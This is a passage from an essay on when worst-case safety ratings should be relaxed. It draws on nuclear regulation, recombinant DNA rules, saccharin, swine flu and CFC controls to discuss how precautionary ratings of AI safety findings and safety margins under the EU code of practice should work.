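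This works only if the developer believes that good evidence will lower the rating. The appendix acknowledges that researchers may give up if the EPA seems uninterested in evidence that a risk is overstated. The EPA said it would keep its default assumptions "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but did not say how much evidence it would need to change them. The appendix proposes that the agency change a default when there is persuasive evidence for an alternative, as shown by a general consensus of knowledgeable scientists.

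Consensus may take too long for AI, since a newer model can replace the one in question within months. A provisional rating doesn't have to wait for consensus, because the rater must name the deciding test result in advance. Naming it in advance also makes it harder for the rater to explain away a good result, or for the developer to present a weak one as decisive.

Some worst-case rules discourage testing. Nichols and Zeckhauser noticed that when the EPA relied on the most sensitive animals, testing more species could raise its risk estimate but never lower it. Suppose several tests measure the same risk, and each is typically off by a factor of three in either direction. The highest of four results will typically be about three times too high, and the highest of ten about five times. A company that expects to be rated on its worst result can therefore expect a better rating if it stops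 after one test.

Whether to use the highest score or the average depends on what causes the errors. Testers often fail to get an AI model to do everything it can, which is why OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound. If that is the main source of error, the highest score is probably the closest to the truth. Averaging makes more sense when the errors go both ways, as when graders disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

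Developers can also avoid bad ratings by not looking for problems, because only findings get rated. A careful developer might test widely and publish a dozen precautionary ratings, while a careless one publishes none and appears safer. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a similar imbalance between new and existing products. New products had to be proved safe, but existing ones were presumed safe until proved harmful, so people often didn't assess the risks of the old product that a new one would replace.

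A worst-case rule rewards testing only if the rule also applies to dangers that nobody has tested for, which in practice requires a minimum set of tests. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, partly addresses this. It says that appropriate measures will often mean using at least the state of the art, unless a developer can conclusively rule out the risk with a less advanced method.

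"We could not rule it out" may also mean that nobody tried very hard. In another of the Safety Case Forum's examples, safety staff asked specialists whether radioactive packages in a store would overheat and leak if the ventilation failed. Four weeks later, the specialists replied that they couldn't prove a release was impossible. The staff assumed a release would happen and spent several weeks studying the consequences. They concluded that the store needed another fan with a separate electricity supply and a backup generator, strict instructions for operators, and a new emergency procedure with yearly practice.

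Then they went back to the specialists, who turned out to have spent very little time on the question. The specialists hadn't modelled heat loss through conduction or looked in detail at how hot the packages would have to get to leak. A fuller analysis showed that no release could reasonably occur.

A precautionary rating should therefore record how much work went into trying to rule the level out. A provisional rating also needs a deadline, which would have helped here because the staff would have had to go back to the specialists on a fixed day, whether or not the precautions had become a nuisance. If the precautions had been easy to follow, the staff might never have asked again.

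Raters have their own incentives, such as avoiding blame. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving a bad drug compared with rejecting a good one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. The Safety Case Forum has met engineers who think a structure is very likely to be strong enough but won't write that down, sometimes because they fear liability.

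AI developers that rate their own models have an incentive to rate risks low, since a high rating can delay a product. If they are required to add a margin to their estimate, they can lower the estimate to offset it. Publishing the estimate and the margin separately will therefore help most when someone independent checks the estimate.

### Safety margins in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes safety margins. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety commitments apply to models with "systemic risk". A developer that signs the code agrees to estimate each systemic risk, judge whether it is acceptable by criteria the developer has specified, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead.

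The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that before release, the developer must compare each risk with preset tiers and work out how much its safeguards reduce that risk. The developer must also quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps in its evaluations and the chance that its safeguards will fail.

This is close to applying the margin once, at the end, and the margin is meant to depend on how good the evidence is. The developer could still count the same doubt twice if it assumes the worst about a gap in its tests when it estimates the risk and then adds a margin for the same gap. To avoid this, it would have to label the cautious assumptions in its estimate, as the Safety Case Forum recommends for nuclear analyses.

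A margin is also hard to quantify when a tier is defined by what a model can do and not by a probability. One workable version is to treat a model as having reached a tier when its test results come within a stated distance of it. For example, if the tier requires a model to complete eight of ten expert tasks, the developer could treat a model that completes six as having reached it. A regulator could then see the two-task margin and ask why it wasn't one or four.

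Developers have to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it, but they need to publish only summaries, and only as necessary. The AI Office can therefore compare margins across companies, which the public may not be able to do. It could ask, for instance, why a company with weak tests chose a smaller margin than a competitor with strong ones.

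## How nuclear regulation relaxed its worst-case assumptions

The NRC now tells its staff not to let uncertainty bias ratings upward, but American nuclear regulation began with worst-case assumptions. In the 1960s and early 1970s, nobody knew in much detail how a reactor would behave in a severe accident, so regulators prescribed pessimistic assumptions and approved a plant only if calculations based on them showed it would be safe. They later relaxed many of these assumptions, usually after experiments or a real accident had shown what actually happens. These rules concern plant design, not the rating of findings, but they involve the same choice between using a best estimate and adding a deliberate safety margin.

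### Emergency core cooling

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because its radioactive contents go on decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to flood the core before the fuel's metal cladding gets hotter than 2,200°F, or about 1,200°C. Operators calculate whether the pumps would do this in time, because nobody can test it by breaking a pipe at a working plant.

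The rules for that calculation, known as Appendix K, date from January 1974. Analysts had to assume the reactor had been running at 102 percent of its licensed power, which the NRC (1999) explained as an allowance for instrument error. They also had to add 20 percent to the standard curve for decay heat and consider the largest pipe breaking completely, with water pouring out of both ends.

Researchers then spent more than a decade staging such accidents. At the LOFT facility in Idaho, a small reactor built for this purpose, the cladding stayed below 700°C in the first two large-break tests with nuclear fuel, although the reactor was running below full power. By 1988 the NRC was confident that real cladding temperatures would be much lower than Appendix K calculations suggested. In the Federal Register (1988), it warned that unrealistic calculations could lead to worse cooling systems and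 operating procedures. The calculations also restricted the operation of some reactors, which made electricity more expensive.

The 1988 rule let operators use a realistic model instead, if they estimated its uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC accepted the 95th percentile as high enough. One of its commissioners had asked whether to require a further explicit margin, but the agency thought that would defeat the purpose of a realistic calculation. Operators could therefore replace a set of worst-case assumptions with one margin applied at the end. That margin still biases the estimate substantially upward, equivalent to the cost ratio of 19 worked out earlier.

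One critic argued that the rule was illegal because its only purpose was to save money, and that large margins did no harm. The NRC replied that margins exist to cover uncertainty and should shrink as the uncertainty does, and that the money could often do more for safety elsewhere. The critic also cited a 1975 General Electric study that found small margins and a poor understanding of these accidents. The NRC agreed that much of this had been true in 1975, but most of the research came later.

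The NRC relaxed its worst-case assumptions while the evidence still had gaps. The full-scale tests of how much emergency water would bypass the core were unfinished, though the one completed test had shown more margin than researchers had expected from the small-scale tests. Reviewers generally liked the NRC's own method for estimating uncertainty, but nobody had yet demonstrated it for small breaks or for the reflooding of the core after a large break, and some doubted that anyone could. The NRC required operators to account for the remaining uncertainty in their calculations.

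The research also showed that one heat-transfer formula approved in Appendix K was too optimistic, because under some conditions it overstated how quickly the fuel would cool. The NRC removed the formula from the approved list but let plants that already relied on it keep using it, because the rest of their calculation was pessimistic enough to cover the error. An operator that changed its model in a way that lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more could no longer use the formula under the conditions where it overstated cooling.

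This case is a good argument for a large general margin, which can protect people from undiscovered mistakes. It also shows the danger of removing cautious assumptions one at a time, since any of them may be compensating for an error elsewhere. The NRC's reporting rules partly guarded against this. Operators had to add up the sizes of all errors and changes, whether they raised or lowered the temperature, and report within 30 days if the total exceeded 50°F. This meant they had to report two large errors even if the errors cancelled out.

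Operators could also keep using Appendix K indefinitely, and most core-cooling evaluations still used it eleven years later (NRC, 1999). The NRC thought a large break was so unlikely that the choice of method had little effect on public risk.

In February 2000 an NRC advisory committee reviewed another relaxation, for plants that could measure their power more precisely. An operator whose measurements were accurate to within 0.6 percent, for example, could assume 100.6 percent of licensed power instead of 102, so that the margin matched the measurement uncertainty it was supposed to cover.

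Focusing on the largest break may have drawn attention away from more likely accidents. In 1979, cooling water at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania escaped through a valve that had stuck open, which amounts to a small break. Afterwards the NRC asked the industry to make its models of small breaks more realistic.

### The release of radioactive material

Regulators also had to assume how much radioactive material a melting core would release into the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. They took their figures from TID-14844, a 1962 report by the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. These figures came largely from experiments in the late 1950s on heated pellets of irradiated fuel. *Accident Source Terms for Light-Water Nuclear Power Plants* (NUREG-1465; Soffer, Burson and colleagues, 1995) set out new figures for future plants, which operators of existing plants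 could also choose to adopt.

| | Older licensing assumption | 1995 figures for pressurised-water reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | All at once | In stages, over about 12 hours |
| Share of the core's iodine released | 50%, half of which settles very quickly | 40% before the core melts through its vessel, 75% in total |
| Form of the iodine | 91% elemental, 5% particles, 4% organic compounds | At least 95% caesium iodide |
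| Share of the core's caesium released | Left out of the main calculation | 30% before the core melts through its vessel, 75% in total |

Three Mile Island had prompted the new research because far less iodine escaped from the plant than licensing calculations predicted. Rosen and Jankowski wrote in *Reassessing releases* that by 1985 investigators knew the damage was worse than people had first thought. About 30 percent of the upper core was empty space, and up to 20 percent of the core might have ended up at the bottom of the vessel. More than 20 percent of the iodine and more than half of the caesium had left the reactor's cooling system. But the vessel and the containment held, and most of this material stayed in the basement.

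Over the whole accident, the new figures put more iodine into the containment than the old ones did, and much more caesium. But less iodine was expected to escape, mainly because of its timing and chemistry. Caesium iodide dissolves in water, and if the water's pH stays at 7 or above, less than 1 percent of the dissolved iodine turns back into a form that can escape into the air. If nobody controls the pH, a large fraction does. With control, Soffer and colleagues put organic iodine, which sprays and filters don't easily remove, at no more than 0.15 percent of the total, compared with 4 percent before. The lower figure is safe to use only if the plant keeps its water from turning acidic, so the plant has to maintain a specific condition instead of relying on a general margin.

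The old assumption also fell short of the worst case. Analysts assumed that the containment would stay intact and leak only at its maximum permitted rate. In the most severe accidents, the containment fails or the release bypasses it, and the consequences can be much greater. Rosen and Jankowski also explain that regulators expected the exaggerated iodine release to make up for leaving out nearly all the other solid materials. The NRC now forbids this kind of balancing when its staff rate findings. Even when the errors offset each other in the total, they can mislead engineers who design particular parts. An engineer might, for example, design a filter for gas when most of the iodine will arrive as particles.

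Soffer and colleagues chose most of their release figures to be "representative or typical, rather than conservative or bounding". For the elements that evaporate least easily, the mean of the experts' estimates was above the 75th percentile, and newer research indicated that the mean was too high. Soffer and colleagues used the 75th percentile instead.

Rosen and Jankowski had warned that results from one plant might not apply to another and that no single table could describe every reactor. Soffer and colleagues partly addressed this by giving separate tables for the two main reactor types and letting applicants justify different figures for their own designs.

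### Realism as a policy

The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) made realism a general policy. Under the policy, risk assessments that support regulatory decisions should be "as realistic as practicable", and staff should use them to reduce unnecessary conservatism and, where appropriate, to propose new requirements. One commenter worried that the policy favoured deregulation, while another feared it would add a layer of regulation.

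A realistic analysis can find dangers that a worst-case rule leaves out. The regulators' Reactor Safety Study of 1975 concluded that most of the risk came from accidents more severe than the "maximum credible accidents" that plants had to withstand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later used risk assessment in writing a rule that added requirements for the loss of all normal and backup alternating-current power at a plant.

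The Commission kept its older approach alongside the new one. It still wanted several layers of protection, and it didn't think the industry's existing plant studies were a complete basis for decisions about risk. It also observed that risk assessments often expose gaps in knowledge that already existed under the older rules. Regulators had hoped that the assumptions those rules prescribed were cautious enough to cover the gaps.

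### The oversight changes of 2026

The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear deployment, led the NRC to revise its inspection programme. In the manual that took effect on 18 May 2026, the NRC moved and re-evaluated the criteria that separate Green findings from Minor problems, which don't count as findings and get no colour. The change was meant to make decisions about the smallest problems more consistent and less dependent on an inspector's judgement. The NRC did not change how it evaluates anything above Green.

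Inspectors can also drop an issue when it is unclear whether a requirement applies, finding out would take a lot of work, and the issue would have very low significance anyway. This is a sensible way to save effort, because a wrong answer about one small lapse usually does little harm. The risk is that inspectors will record fewer small lapses and so take longer to notice a pattern.

### Low-dose radiation after the 2025 executive order

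The linear no-threshold model assumes that cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose, however small the dose. American regulators have set dose limits and also required licensees to keep exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below those limits. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both the model and ALARA. The proposed rule appeared in July 2026, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called it potentially the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991.

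The NRC proposes to remove ALARA and require specific protective measures as workers' expected doses rise. It would keep the main dose limits, but workers could exceed some annual limits if they stayed within multi-year limits, and the agency could allow variances from public limits case by case.

The agency doesn't claim to have shown that low doses are harmless. It still considers the methods behind its standards sound, and it notes that studies can't easily settle the question because about 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. A common estimate is that each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. At that rate, a dose of 1 millisievert would cause about five extra deaths among 100,000 people. Around 20,000 of them would die of solid cancers without it, and chance alone would typically move that number by more than 100. Even if researchers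 knew the normal death rate exactly, they would need about 256 million exposed people for the expected effect to be twice the typical chance variation. At 100 millisieverts, they would need only about 26,000.

In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the linear model. It found no compelling evidence for the petitioners' theory that low doses are beneficial, and it defended ALARA as a requirement to take reasonable measures, not to reach the lowest possible dose. In 2026 it argued mainly that ALARA has been hard to apply. Operators can't tell when they have done enough, inspectors may enforce it inconsistently, and companies often spend far more to avoid a given dose than that reduction is worth under the NRC's own guidance.

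These may be good reasons to change the rule. A regulator can decide that a precaution costs too much without having learned that the danger is smaller. In the core-cooling change, by contrast, experiments had reduced the uncertainty. The quantified savings from changing this rule are modest, at about $9.5 million a year for the industry and roughly another $1 million for regulators, though the NRC expects benefits it couldn't quantify.

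The NRC was slower to act on evidence for stricter limits. Studies suggest that radiation may damage the lens of the eye at lower doses than scientists used to think, and a national advisory council has recommended cutting the annual limit for workers' eyes from 15 rem to 5. The NRC called the findings preliminary and left the limit unchanged. If the NRC won't tighten a limit because the evidence is uncertain, it should have to explain why it accepts uncertainty when it removes a precaution.

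McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, quoted the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". He expected little change at existing large reactors and faster work on new, smaller ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, objects that the NRC is dropping ALARA while confirming the science behind it. The American Institute of Physics reported that the Energy Department had already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees and that the NRC planned to issue its final rules in November 2026.

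### What shutting down reactors cost

An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 caused three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant to melt down. Over the next 14 months, all of Japan's other reactors stopped too, and utilities burned more imported fossil fuel. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied how this affected electricity prices and deaths. Prices rose by as much as 38 percent, depending on how much each region had relied on nuclear power. Neidell and colleagues estimated how much the higher prices reduced electricity use, and how much more dangerous cold weather became as people heated their homes less.

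They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 percent of the population. By comparison, they cited an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant. That evacuation was also a precaution, although some of it was clearly necessary.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the shutdown, because the accident had already happened and closing other reactors couldn't prevent those deaths. The shutdown's benefit was a lower chance of another accident, at plants whose earthquake and tsunami defences Japan had good reason to re-examine. It is also uncertain what caused the extra deaths. In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) attributed them mainly to government campaigns to save electricity, and found the effect especially on very hot days. If they are right, Japan might have avoided some of the deaths by running its campaigns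 differently, even with the reactors off.

Germany shut down eight of its 17 reactors within months of Fukushima and closed the rest by 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data and machine learning to estimate how other power plants would have run without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. Their 2019 working paper put the phase-out's cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from roughly 1,100 additional air pollution deaths a year. The version published in 2022 gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion.

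The size of that revision shows how much the total depends on assumptions, including the value of a life and the harm from small amounts of pollution. The total also depends on what Germany would have built without the phase-out. It might have added less wind and solar power, in which case the closures cost less than the estimate. The cost should also fall as Germany burns less coal.

A break-even calculation avoids some of these problems. If the closures did cause 1,100 deaths a year, they would have to prevent, on average, one accident killing 10,000 people about every nine years to make up for them, or one killing 100,000 about every 90 years. Those rates are far higher than most estimates for reactors like Germany's, so the closures would still have caused more deaths than they prevented even if those estimates were much too low. The calculation leaves out abandoned land and other damage,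 but these would have to be enormous to reverse the conclusion.

### The warnings before Fukushima

Before the accident, Japan had made the opposite mistake. A government earthquake committee concluded in 2002 that a very large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. In 2008 TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that such an earthquake could send a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres against the plant. The main buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level, and the official estimate of tsunami height at the plant was less than 6 metres.

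TEPCO's managers asked an engineering society to study the matter further and did not strengthen the plant in the meantime. The company gave regulators the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of roughly 14 to 15 metres flooded the site and disabled nearly all its backup power. In 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made. In *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, Acton and Hibbs (2012) also blamed TEPCO and its regulator for paying too little attention to evidence of past tsunamis.

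Waiting for more information can be valuable, but TEPCO kept the plant running while it waited, so the people nearby remained at risk. Precautions such as watertight doors or backup power on higher ground would have been much cheaper than a shutdown. A worst-case rating of the 2008 calculation might have led to such precautions even if the engineers still doubted the figure.

The Fukushima case is easy to overstate in hindsight. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable, because a sea wall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the actual one, which came from a much larger earthquake. One judge dissented, arguing that the government should also have considered making the buildings watertight. People also forget warnings that didn't come true, so one case can't show how often such warnings deserve a response. But the 2008 calculation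 concerned a particular plant, had a plausible mechanism and came from the company's own work, so it was a much stronger warning than one about a merely imaginable disaster.

The plant's 40 years without a tsunami that large were very weak evidence that the danger was small. Such a record is almost equally likely whether the danger is large or small: the chance is 96 percent if a tsunami that large comes once in 1,000 years on average, and 99.6 percent if it comes once in 10,000 years.

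### What made relaxation possible

The best-supported relaxations depended on repeatable tests. Researchers could stage a loss of coolant, measure the cladding temperature, and repeat the test with a different break or a larger vessel. Each result could have shown that the cautious assumption was right, and the discovery of the faulty heat-transfer formula did count against relaxation.

Operating experience helped where the relevant events were frequent enough to measure. Hundreds of reactors provide plenty of data on pumps, valves and instruments, so a regulator can replace a pessimistic failure rate with a measured one. Experience provides much less evidence about rare floods, and very little about extra cancers that are too few to detect above the normal number.

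The Three Mile Island accident provided evidence the experiments couldn't, from a melted core in a full-sized plant. Investigators had years to examine the damage and trace where the iodine and caesium had gone, because the containment had held and the surrounding area was unharmed. A regulator can't count on learning this way about a hazard if the first serious accident might be too severe to recover from, and whether AI poses such hazards is disputed.

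## Environmental and biological precautions that were relaxed or confirmed

Reactor engineers could stage the accident they feared and measure what happened. Biologists who worried about genetic engineering in the 1970s had a harder problem, because they were afraid to do the experiments that might show whether it was dangerous.

### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist phoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. By 1973 other researchers had an easy way to join DNA from almost any two sources.

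In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, although it had no evidence that anyone had been harmed. The first kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Containment was supposed to match the estimated risk, but to be stricter at first and change as people learned more. The scientists deferred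 only a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins. So most of the work temporarily got stricter precautions than its estimated risk required, and only the deferred experiments were rated close to the worst case.

Donald Fredrickson soon had to turn this agreement into rules, as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) points out that the answers would have to come from the experiments the scientists were restricting.

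The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, and within six months they clearly needed revising. But they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years, according to Fredrickson in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The NIH had promised frequent revisions without setting up a procedure for making them. Some of the uncertainty about the risks arose because the molecular biologists who wrote the rules had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, could start an epidemic.

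Several kinds of evidence supported relaxing the rules. When volunteers swallowed the K-12 strain, it disappeared from their guts within about a week. Infection experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that adding foreign DNA would not turn the strain into an epidemic pathogen. The same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so a bacterium carrying a random piece of animal DNA usually can't make the animal's protein. By late 1977 Berg no longer thought the evidence supported his original fear.

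NIH researchers also tested the danger directly. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. A lawsuit had tried to block the experiment, but a court refused in March 1978. Blocking it as a precaution would have kept researchers from testing whether the precaution was necessary.

Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records how the rules changed:

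| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | New procedure for revisions; many experiments exempt and less containment for others |
| January 1980 | Less containment for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of studies |
| November 1980 | Containment requirements lowered again |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 exempt, after a letter from representatives of local safety committees |
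| April 1982 | Rules revised again, but still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

In 1981, David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, proposed making the rules for recombinant DNA research voluntary, but the advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) decided against it. Under the NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994), researchers still needed approval to clone genes for potent toxins. People already knew that toxins and pathogens were dangerous, whereas the danger from joining harmless pieces of DNA had been a conjecture.

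LeRoy Walters, a former member of the committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed the research by two or three years at most. He thinks the early caution was at least partly prudent, and that the lack of a revision process may have been a bigger problem than the strictness of the first rules. The delay still did substantial harm if it also held back medicines. But much of the delay came after 1976, when better procedures could have shortened it without giving up the initial caution.

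### Saccharin and the Delaney rule

In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumours in male rats whose diet was 5 percent saccharin, far more than people eat. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban because a 1958 law, the Delaney clause, prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. But saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and the proposal was very unpopular. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead.

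A large study of bladder cancer patients soon found no overall increase in risk among people who used artificial sweeteners. Researchers later concluded that high doses of saccharin probably harm rats by helping crystals form in their urine, which has an unusual composition. The crystals damage the bladder lining, and the repeated regrowth of cells leads to tumours. Human urine doesn't form these crystals in the same way. The US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens in May 2000, and Congress ended the warning label that December.

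Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, count the label as a false alarm but defend the decision, because nobody in 1977 could have known that the rat result was irrelevant to people. That is a fair defence of the label, which left people free to buy saccharin, but a weaker one of the ban, which would have let a single animal result overrule any comparison of costs. The label also lasted a long time for a provisional measure, staying in place until 2000, nine years after the FDA withdrew its proposed ban.

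The Delaney clause caused different problems for pesticides. It applied to residues that became more concentrated in processed food, such as tomato paste, but not to the same pesticide on a fresh tomato. It could also block a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers kept using older, more dangerous ones. The EPA tried to make exceptions for negligible risks, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the law didn't allow them.

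In 1996 Congress replaced the zero-risk rule for pesticide residues with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm, for both raw and processed food. It also told the EPA to add a tenfold safety margin for infants and children unless reliable data supported a different one. The new law was therefore less strict about trivial cancer risks and stricter about children. Congress changed the rule because it had concluded that a rule with no cut-off for small risks was protecting people badly, not because it had learned that the pesticides were safe. A worst-case rating with no cut-off might have the same problem.

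### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often cite cases like saccharin. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined how many of these cases were genuine. The researchers searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 alleged examples of needless regulation.

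They accepted a case only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk wasn't real. High confidence meant a probability of at least 67 percent. For each case they looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for national reviews, and turned to individual journal articles if they found neither. Hansen and Tickner's later chapter lists all 88 verdicts, which add up as follows:

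| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Vaccines and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Avoiding one risk created another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three genuine cases were a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, a long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

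In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt but objected to how the researchers decided that a risk was "real". He says they sometimes treated deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. If so, they were using regulators' earlier caution as evidence that the caution was justified.

The unsettled cases matter even more. Only 32 of the 88 cases have a clear answer by the researchers' own standard. Of these, 28 were real risks and four were false alarms. If half of the unsettled cases proved harmless, and regulators had acted in all of those, false alarms would rise from four to 20.

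The way the cases were selected also limits what we can conclude from them. Most came from four works by people who were looking for exaggerated fears. These critics presumably chose examples they found persuasive, so their case is weaker because so few held up. But a collection of famous disputes will miss unnecessary rules that got little attention. This one also missed the early restrictions on recombinant DNA, perhaps the best-known precaution that scientists later relaxed.

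Hansen and Tickner's count shows that critics calling something a false alarm is poor evidence that it was one. The count can't show that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards, as they conclude, because they didn't sample from all precautions or count missed hazards in the same way.

The swine flu case shows how much harm a genuine false alarm can do. In January 1976 a new flu strain infected 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey, killing one. It resembled the strain that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The feared epidemic never came, but about 40 million people got the vaccine before the government suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. At the rates Hansen and Tickner give, between 200 and 400 of them would have developed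 it.

The decision to prepare was still reasonable. The 1957 and 1968 pandemics had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. A vaccine that could prevent half of such a loss was worth spending $135 million on, on financial grounds alone, if the chance of a pandemic exceeded about 4 to 7 percent. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, which would have kept much of the protection without exposing 40 million people to side effects. Others thought distribution would then take too long. They might have been right, but the official minutes suggest that the committee never properly discussed the proposal.

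### Chlorofluorocarbons

One of the 88 alleged false alarms was the destruction of the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear signal for action to that year, though some people think scientists missed earlier clues.

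The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone caused by CFCs. Substitutes were cheap, so the ban didn't require much confidence that CFCs destroyed ozone. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 percent.

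A year later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third. Like the Castle Bravo calculation, the models had left out important reactions, in this case on the surfaces of cloud particles in the very cold polar air. Someone who had followed the best estimate would have been relaxing precautions just before this report.

Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty also required regular scientific reviews. As the evidence grew stronger, governments tightened the limits, and industrial countries agreed to end nearly all production by 1996.

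The harm has been slow to reverse because CFCs stay in the atmosphere so long. CFC-12 has an average lifetime of about 100 years, so about 61 percent of what people release in a given year is still there 50 years later. An international assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Waiting for proof would have added decades of damage that later restrictions could not have prevented.

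### When a relaxed precaution was still a good decision

These precautions may have been justified even where the danger turned out not to be real. Suppose regulators take 20 precautions, each against an independent danger with a 5 percent chance of being real, and each justified by the size of the possible harm relative to the burden of preventing it. On average, 19 of the dangers will turn out not to be real, and there is a 36 percent chance that none will be.

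It is fairer to judge a precaution by whether the people involved used what they could have known at the time, and whether a less burdensome precaution would have done nearly as well. The recombinant DNA moratorium passes this test fairly easily because it was short and covered a few experiments that scientists could do later. The 1976 guidelines do less well because infection experts could have corrected some of the assumptions before the NIH adopted the guidelines. The saccharin label passes, but the Delaney clause mostly doesn't, since it prevented regulators from considering how large a risk was.

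The CFC controls differ from the other precautions in the consequences of a mistake. If the theory had been wrong, companies would have spent money on unnecessary substitutes and could have gone back to CFCs. Since it was right, a delay would have left more chlorine in the atmosphere for most of a century. The option value of early controls, which kept the reversible choice open, would have justified some of them even if the ozone hole had never appeared.

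As with reactors, precautions were easier to relax when researchers could test the particular mechanism of harm, for example by feeding K-12 to volunteers or finding out why rats got tumours. Years without an accident were weaker evidence, since spray cans had been in use for decades before anyone noticed damage to the ozone layer.

Some precautions also survive because regulators have no power to end them. The Delaney clause still applies to food additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food because high doses cause cancer in male rats, although the agency said that the hormonal mechanism responsible doesn't occur in humans. Similar evidence cleared saccharin, but the law didn't let the FDA take this evidence into account for Red No. 3.

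## Whether AI failures differ in kind

Regulators relaxed their caution about reactors and recombinant DNA after researchers had tested the feared mechanism or people had survived and studied an accident. Some people who worry about AI think neither will happen in time for the failures that matter most. If they are right, a high rating for an AI finding could stay justified long after a similar precaution in another field would have ended.

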